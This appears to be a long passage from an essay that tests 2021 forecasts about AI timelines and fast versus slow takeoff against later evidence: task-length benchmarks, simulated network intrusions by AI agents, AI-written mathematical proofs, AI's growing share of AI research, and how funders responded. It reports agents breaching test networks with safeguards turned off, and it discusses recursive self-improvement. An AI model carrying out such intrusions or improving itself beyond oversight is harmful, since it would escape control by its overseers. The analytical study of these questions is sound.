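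Estimates of the saving vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of two at every scale. Forethought cites one paper that finds a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and another that finds a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the saving grows with compute. At Cotra's rate of one halving every two years, a twofold saving equals two years of progress, a 7-fold saving between five and six, and a 20-fold saving almost nine. On the higher estimates, this one technique accounts for a large part of the progress she had allowed for the whole decade.

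Yudkowsky deserves only a little credit for the example, since he doubted it would work and picked it to make a general point. He was arguing that researchers would keep finding methods that needed less compute, including some that people in 2021 already knew about.

### A wrong rate and a usable unit

Yudkowsky was right to be suspicious of the parameter, which he called "tunable" and "underdetermined", but he never proposed a rate of his own that the later measurements could confirm.

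Yudkowsky's stronger claim was that new knowledge should not be represented as a reduction in the compute required, because the builders of AGI would use compute differently. So far Cotra has done better on this point. Astral Codex Ten observes that people have been able to measure algorithmic improvements since 2020 as a multiple of compute. A forecaster who had kept her framework, but tripled efficiency each year and removed the limit on total efficiency gains, would have produced a date that looks reasonable today.

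The backtests still identified a real fault. For a change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers, the multiple by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed depends on the scale at which researchers measure it, and it may not exist for the change from the methods of 2006. This affected Cotra's framework less than it could have because the leading developers kept using transformers and adding compute.

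It is less clear that the unit works for reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Forethought thinks this training probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, but says nobody has measured how its benefit changes with compute. It seems to work badly in small models, because a model that almost never succeeds produces few correct answers to reward. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in initial training compute. That estimate doesn't account for the test-time compute that reasoning models use.

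## 2022 to 2026: whether measured AI progress was smooth or sudden

In 2021 Christiano thought developers would build the first version of each useful ability before it mattered much, then steadily improve it. In his log with Yudkowsky, he calls this timing the key to whether a discontinuity happens. He expected AI to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks while investment in AI kept rising. Yudkowsky expected AI to move through that range faster and faster, and thought some system would cross a threshold with little sign of it in world output beforehand.

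When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had only a rough feeling that AI had progressed faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020. METR has since provided a usable measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### The length of tasks

METR gives AI agents and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the typical time experts take when they succeed. According to a review of the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success and counted running out of time after eight hours as a failure. For each model, METR fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The length at which that chance is 50% is the model's *time horizon*. It measures difficulty,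 not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The last figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled about 12 times in a little over six years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, the accelerating kind of curve that Christiano's model of AI-driven research produces.

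Growth then sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but 131 days since 2023. An earlier version of the test gave 165 days since 2023, so the size of the speed-up depends partly on which tasks METR includes. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, after publishing these figures. A commentary on the new test, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's first estimate. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Developers could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was small, but they can't keep raising its share of the total.

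The speed-up is small compared with the historical jumps that AI Impacts counted. In the ten months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about sixfold, which would have taken 18 months at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. This put AI about eight months ahead of the old trend, whereas AI Impacts required a lead of ten years for even a moderate jump. Astral Codex Ten identifies only two such accelerations in the history of AI, this one and a faster rise in the size of training runs from around 2010. It concludes that Cotra's bet on smooth and measurable progress has mostly proved correct so far.

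METR's data favour gradualism up to early 2026. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that he would have extrapolated the same trend. He also said his view would survive if the dangerous system made no big jump on existing tasks but improved much faster on tasks that few people were watching. METR's tasks have clearer instructions than most real work and are scored automatically, and METR finds that AI does worse on messier tasks. METR sees similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differ widely between fields.

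METR's graph also becomes unreliable just before the most striking results of 2026. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days after Claude Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 60 hours by early December, but METR has published nothing that could confirm this.

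Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's own index had risen at a steady rate, although the company's new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. An outside index shows a bigger leap. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 53 for the model, up 23 points from Google's previous full-sized model.

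Much of that leap reflects Google's release schedule. The company had released no full-sized model for more than seven months, and its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, so Google had only caught up with a rival. Christiano had predicted that usefulness would rise smoothly, in steps whose size depended on arbitrary decisions about release timing.

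### Network attacks and freelance work

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents can break into simulated company networks. No model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

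A test that scores only final success can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump from never succeeding to always succeeding. If an attack takes 30 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of its attacks. At 99% it will complete 74%, and at 99.9% it will complete 97%. Real agents can retry some steps, so these figures are only illustrative. A gradualist can also point out that a model beat the easier network eight months earlier.

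A defender of the other view would reply that a network's owner cares whether the attacker gets in, and that this outcome changed within a few model releases. The result supports Yudkowsky's claim that smooth technological progress needn't have smooth effects, but it is weaker evidence of a jump in the technology itself. It also doesn't yet show a sudden effect on real companies, because the simulated network had no active defenders, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

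The Remote Labor Index is closer to what Christiano wanted to measure, since it uses work that people have paid for. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

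These scores fit Christiano's picture of a nearly useless first version followed by better ones, since several companies had agents that scored between the early 2.5% and the later 41.3%. But the speed of progress fits Yudkowsky's view better, because AI went from failing nearly all of these projects to matching professionals on two-fifths of them in 13 months.

### Mathematics and the human range

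AI went through the upper part of the human range in mathematics even faster than it had in Go. A year after the Olympiad gold that settled the bet, AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores at the new contest, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. By then AI was also solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians:

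- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.
- By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.
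- On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s.
- The same month, researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI.

In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described another result, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. He saw it as an early example of research by "mostly automated synthetic researchers", whose results people have to work to understand.

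The leap in Go that had impressed Yudkowsky took four years. In mathematics, AI went from an Olympiad silver medal in 2024 to solving famous open problems in less than two and a half years. This favours his prediction that the time AI takes to go from human to superhuman ability would shrink. The comparison is rough because no single scale covers both school contests and research, and an AI can find a clever counterexample but still be worse than a mathematician at other parts of the job.

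Christiano could reply that the transition still took years and had intermediate stages, and that far more money went into these systems than into early Go programs. The way the results arrived also supports him. Although a proof of an open problem always looks sudden, because the problem goes from open to solved in a day, two competing companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, both using general AI models from the most heavily funded part of the field. None of these results came from an odd prototype with no close rival, which Yudkowsky had thought might produce the decisive advance.

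One of their abandoned bets was on whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before world output grew by a sustained 7% a year. World growth is still far below that. If this proof counts, and if Yudkowsky's forecasts of 40% to 65% also apply to a proof before 7% growth, he gains between a quarter of a bit and one bit under the scoring rule from their Olympiad bet. But he had imagined AI proving the hypothesis before it made anyone rich, and by 2026 AI was already a huge industry.

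### Investment and world output

Christiano had expected Google alone to eventually spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Some of that pays for services to customers, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it is on the scale he expected. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the data-centre boom.

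Spending of this size doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, whose model conflicted only with investment in the trillions. He had asked Christiano why "trillions" mattered, since companies investing "mere hundreds of billions" would already find it hard to get far ahead of each other. Christiano was partly talking about the industry's cumulative investment, and a company spending at Alphabet's current rate would reach a trillion dollars in about five years. The record therefore favours Christiano, and will do so more clearly if the boom continues. He also thought revenues in the trillions were probable, but they haven't reached that level.

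His forecast that Nvidia would lose ground went badly, since in 2024 it became the world's most valuable listed company.

The AI boom has hardly changed economic growth. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because companies spend most of the money on imports, which count towards other countries' output. The total is about 0.6% with the effects of the stock-market boom included. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

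GDP has stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky expected. Christiano forecast a year of 10% world growth, which would take about seven percentage points of extra growth, more than ten times the whole effect that Furman finds in the United States. But he gave no date for this and didn't expect it by 2026, so ordinary growth so far favours neither view on its own.

It becomes a problem for Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff if superintelligence is near. The four-year doubling that he required can include some ordinary years, so with growth of 3% in 2025 and 2026, output could still complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. It would have to grow by something like 30% in 2027 and 50% in 2028:

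1.03 × 1.03 × 1.30 × 1.50 ≈ 2.07

Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence could exist within a year if nobody deliberately slows down. Takeoff would be fast by his own test if superintelligence then doubled the economy within months, but it could still be slow if the economy took several more years to respond. His estimate is consistent with his earlier view, which never ruled out a fast takeoff.

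A gradualist could now say that AI's abilities and investment in AI have grown fairly smoothly and that GDP lags behind them. That is a reasonable defence, but a gradualist who makes it concedes Yudkowsky's 2021 point that GDP was a bad place to look for warning.

### AI's share of AI research

Christiano expected AI to automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that comes after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen". So far automation has been gradual. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. One complicated code migration took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier.

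Writing code is only part of research, and Christiano's test was whether AI doubles the speed of the whole field. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components. The News International reports that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

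On 29 November, less than two months after that report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, a faster schedule that he also attributed to AI's help.

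His remarks and the October report can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress at its old speed. A lab can also release models more often without improving its best one any faster. Or the speed-up may have begun too recently to show up in the report. The company's safety report is a more careful source on this point than its chief's press interview.

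Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's published figures, the company's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026 the agents' total was still below the humans'. By mid-August the median researcher using coding agents used more than $600 worth of them a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of these users more than $7,000 worth.

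This measures effort, which can grow much faster than results. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's total labour would be 4.1 times its human labour. But experiments also need computing power, and extra researchers have to wait for it. If progress grew only with the square root of labour, research would go about twice as fast, which would just pass Christiano's test. If an agent-workday were worth a tenth of a person's, research would go about 14% faster under the same assumption.

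Outside researchers can't yet say which of these is closer. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says the extent and effects of this automation remain uncertain. Most of the data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work AI takes over in practice.

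Christiano predicted this partial automation, so the evidence somewhat favors gradualism. A defender of Yudkowsky would say that it is also consistent with AI progress being like a reactor just below its critical point, with AI contributing more and more but the gains not yet sustaining themselves. Astral Codex Ten says that recursive self-improvement has barely begun to have effects. It cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AIs need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they can seriously improve themselves, though it adds that this horizon may not correspond to the same length on METR's graph.

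In Christiano's model, once AI doubles the speed of research, the next doubling takes only months, so a steep rise after that would no longer distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's. That point may not be far off. In a 2026 joint statement that Clark reproduces, the signatories, who include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

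## Whether timeline estimates should change what researchers and funders do

Researchers and funders have to plan without knowing whether AI will automate AI research in one year or ten. In December 2021, a commenter on Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky distinguished estimating when AGI will come from deciding what to do in the meantime. Karnofsky had moved his forecast later because he thought people who expect AGI soon carry a burden of proof. The commenter sympathised with this approach to forecasting, but thought that when deciding what to do, the burden should probably fall on people who want to do nothing.

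The argument, which Karnofsky agreed with, depends on which mistake is worse. Someone who thinks AGI is more than a generation away can easily keep postponing preparations, and will be unprepared if it comes sooner. Preparing too early may still leave the world in a better position when AGI arrives.

But preparing early has drawbacks too. A funder that spends everything by 2030 has nothing left for 2035, and people who raise the alarm too soon may find that nobody listens the next time. The burden of proof shifts only where preparing early does little harm compared with being unprepared.

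### Acting as if 10 to 15 years remained

Karnofsky told the commenter that he often acts as though about 10 to 15 years remain, partly because he thinks effort matters especially much in that case. That meant often planning for AGI between about 2031 and 2036, although his median estimate for transformative AI was 2060 and he said only that it had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. If the chance was exactly 10%, effort would have to matter more than nine times as much in the early case for that case to outweigh all the others combined. Karnofsky did not estimate how much more it mattered.

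The habit is easier to defend than that calculation suggests, because much of what would help if AGI came by 2036 would still help if it came in 2060. The habit has also held up better than his median estimate.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the biological anchors report had a narrower use, persuading people who expect AGI in 2100 or later to take earlier dates seriously. These people treat the brain's computation, or evolution's, as the minimum AGI could need. The commenter thought the report's conventional-sounding median date made it acceptable to them, while its wide range of dates let them put real probability on the next few years. On this view, the report mainly affects whether people prepare at all.

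A third commenter thought this undersold the report, since anyone who couldn't say whether AGI was one year or 10,000 years away would learn a lot from it. The report's effect seems to depend on what the reader already believed. Karnofsky said it had lengthened his own timelines by weakening some biological arguments for early dates, but that it may have shortened other people's. He added that it gave people who expected AGI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

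### Two years of warning

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky advised people without inside knowledge to adopt "a general policy which doesn't get more than two years of warning". People who weren't watching closely for signs might get less. He was not forecasting that AGI was two years away.

Soares described a similar position in comments that MIRI used to introduce Yudkowsky's discussion of AGI interventions, an early September 2021 chat with mostly anonymous invitees. He put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. He knew of no project on the brink of AGI but wouldn't have been very shocked to hear of one, and he thought the news might come in two years, or in 10 or 20.

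If people will get only two years' warning, any preparation that takes longer has to start before the evidence is clear. Yudkowsky's main example in the chat was secrecy. AI researchers gain status and pay by publishing, and each step from an internal result to a released model helps others build AGI sooner. He described the remaining time as a common resource that researchers were using up. He wanted DeepMind to let people earn promotion for discoveries they never published, and to wall off some projects from the rest of the company. If a company waited until its system was obviously going to scale to AGI, he said, nearly everything its rivals needed would already be public, and they could catch up in about three months.

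Yudkowsky's policy makes a precise forecast less necessary but still requires a rough one, because it covers when to start and not how much to sacrifice. Secrecy makes it harder to share useful work, and a laboratory that expects AGI in 2060 has less reason to accept that drawback now than one that expects it in 2030. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people's plans imply probabilities even if they never state any, and that his own behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

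He still refused to name a year, calling the practice "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He also thought timelines were bad for people's mental health.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a more practical reason to avoid naming a single year. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks most people would hear "four years" as "between three and five years". If the named year passes without such AI, they may dismiss everyone who gave the warning.

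Ord proposes stating the whole distribution and planning for all of it. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. Stating a distribution seems better than Yudkowsky's silence, because other people can then check whether a plan fits it.

### When a new median changes the plan

To choose a plan, a funder needs to estimate how likely each arrival date is and how valuable its work would be in each case. *Timelines to what?* suggests that, compared with AGI arriving between 2029 and 2036, a given amount of work is worth three times as much if AGI arrives before 2029 and a third as much if it arrives after 2036. It crudely adapts these weights from the median answers to a slightly different question that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asked its staff in 2024.

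Suppose a funder has to choose between two projects. A fast policy project produces one unit of useful work whenever AGI arrives. A training programme produces nothing by 2028, two units by 2034 and six by 2045, because its graduates go on to train others. With the suggested weights, the projects are worth:

| AGI arrives | Value of one unit | Policy project | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
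| 2028 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2034 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2045 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

Multiplying these values by the probability of each date gives the expected value of each project. Here are four possible forecasts:

| Forecast | 2028 | 2034 | 2045 | Median | Policy project | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2034 | 1.13 | **1.60** |
| B | 20% | 25% | 55% | 2045 | 1.03 | **1.60** |
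| C | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2034 | **1.53** | 1.20 |
| D | 55% | 25% | 20% | 2028 | **1.97** | 0.90 |

A funder who moves from forecast A to forecast B should still choose the training programme, even though their median is now 11 years later, because the chance of AGI in 2028 hasn't changed. Moving from A to C leaves the median the same, but the funder should switch to the policy project. Moving from A to D changes both the median and the better choice. If the probability of AGI in 2045 stays at 40%, the policy project becomes the better choice once the probability of AGI in 2028 passes about 32%.

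Funding choices depend as much on how valuable work would be if AGI came at a given date as on how likely that date is. If work were equally valuable whenever AGI came, the training programme would be the best choice under all four forecasts. Two people with identical timelines can therefore disagree completely about what to fund.

Ord uses the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. But if work counts three times as much when AI comes within those five years, the early case has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the later cases have a weight of 0.8, so the book keeps only 0.8 / 1.4, or about 57%. Ord adds that work on AI safety and governance may be more valuable now, while fewer people are doing it, and that this can outweigh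 the risk of finishing too late. He still guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should focus on short timelines, because the danger is greater if AI comes soon and because people can aim their work better at a world that has changed less. These reasons support giving short timelines extra weight, but they don't establish how much.

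### Which decisions depend on the date

Several common choices are sensitive to timelines:

- Training people takes years to pay off. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.
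- Slow research needs time to mature. When the researcher Steve Omohundro proposed making AI safe through mathematical proof, Yudkowsky asked whether he was picturing AGI 70 years away, built by completely different methods. Another participant valued solving many small problems, and Yudkowsky suspected that this person had longer timelines and thought alignment was easier.
- Fast policy work suits short timelines because it can target the politicians and companies in power now. Ord points out that AI arriving in 2035 would meet a different US president, and perhaps different leading companies.
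- The acceptable level of risk changes too. *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline* says it is usually worth waiting a couple of years for better founders, but not when time is very short.
- A funder's spending rate depends on how many useful years remain and on how much money it expects others to bring later.

Some decisions depend little on timeline estimates. A 10% chance of transformative AI within 15 years is already enough reason to take the danger seriously, and moving the median estimate from 2050 to 2040 doesn't change that. Timelines also don't matter when one plan, such as cutting needless delays from grant decisions, does at least as well as the alternatives no matter when transformative AI arrives.

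In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on frontier AI development, argues that most timeline updates don't matter to someone with a strong intervention. The goal of a pause may stay the same under many forecasts, but the campaign's tactics depend on when AGI arrives, since a movement that needs ten years to win over the public is of little use if it has only three.

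### MIRI's turn to seeking a halt

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had little hope for campaigns to slow AI down. When a participant suggested stirring up public fear of the research, he asked what three months or two years of delay would achieve "if we all die at the end". He worried that officials would respond to the fear by insisting that their own country build AGI first, and that it might become impossible to run a project that could use an alignment breakthrough if one came.

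The participant replied that public opposition had delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought the public had rejected good and bad uses alike and driven the science into other countries. He had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but said Earth "was never going to go down that route".

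In a discussion MIRI published on 11 November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestions were mostly about research. MIRI lists building the capacity for large, closed alignment experiments, promoting secrecy in general, and finding more exceptional researchers. He didn't think money was the main shortage, because more of it "just produces more low-quality work".

Less than a year and a half later, Yudkowsky was asking governments to do much of what he had ruled out. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that its main policy aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The 2025 book made the same case to the general public.

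Timelines were only part of the reason MIRI supported a halt. MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction, a claim that compares the pace of alignment research with the pace of AI development and doesn't depend on a particular date. In *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long as the 60-odd years AI research had taken so far. If it takes thirty years, safety work would finish too late whether AGI is five years away or twenty, so the case for a halt is much the same, though a nearer date makes it more urgent.

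An indefinite halt also avoids Yudkowsky's 2021 objection to short delays, because it could last long enough for researchers to solve the problem. It doesn't remove his worry that governments would react to public fear by racing.

### The funder's larger and faster grants

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, one reason Karnofsky gave was that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. With a threshold that low, the funder didn't need to expect transformative AI soon. According to Coefficient Giving, its first grants in the field went mainly to talent pipelines and young research centres, because there were few people to fund and little agreement on what they should do. These investments were slow to produce results, so a funder confident of AGI by 2020 would have had little reason to make them.

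Its priorities have since changed quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field:

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |

The chief executive, Alexander Berger, hadn't expected such a steep rise. In his March 2026 letter, he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because starting new organisations takes a lot of staff time. But he was already paying more attention to short timelines. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and he was struck by how much more accurate the people with short timelines had been.

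Coefficient Giving's two main reasons for urgency about AI are shorter timelines and an expected wave of new philanthropic money, which it wants organisations to be ready to use. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. Berger's letter adds that technical grants grew in 2025 partly because more capable AI had made safety experiments easier.

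The funder says most of its AI work is worth doing even if timelines are long. Claire Zabel leads a separate team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of dates. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain forecast, because a large funder can pay for both projects in the worked example, and each extra dollar spent on one of them probably does less good than the last.

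Someone also has to turn forecasts into grants. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, who did much of the funder's long-range thinking about AI, all left in 2025. Berger welcomed the growth of other organisations that do such work, but said he increasingly needed researchers who could translate it into a funding strategy. He said there was a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan.

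Timelines may now affect spending on other causes. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that AI wealth and short timelines are helping to set budgets for bednets and vaccination. It reports that Coefficient Giving has lowered the cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. The funder said its future money depends on some extremely volatile assets, and that AI's potential to transform global health influenced the decision. Volatile assets are a reason to spend sooner even for a funder with no view about AGI, so timelines explain only part of the change.

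Yudkowsky's warning about late reactions fits the funder's record fairly well. The funder's AI commitments grew about sixfold in two years, after the evidence of rapid progress had become hard to miss. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the funder will have begun its largest effort only about two years earlier. It probably couldn't have spent a billion dollars well in 2019, when MATS was still a side project, but it could have started more projects like that.

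Some of Coefficient Giving's new grants will still need several years to produce results. It is paying Epoch AI $68 million over three years to roughly triple Epoch's capacity. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also took 12 days to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute will need much longer than that to train anyone.
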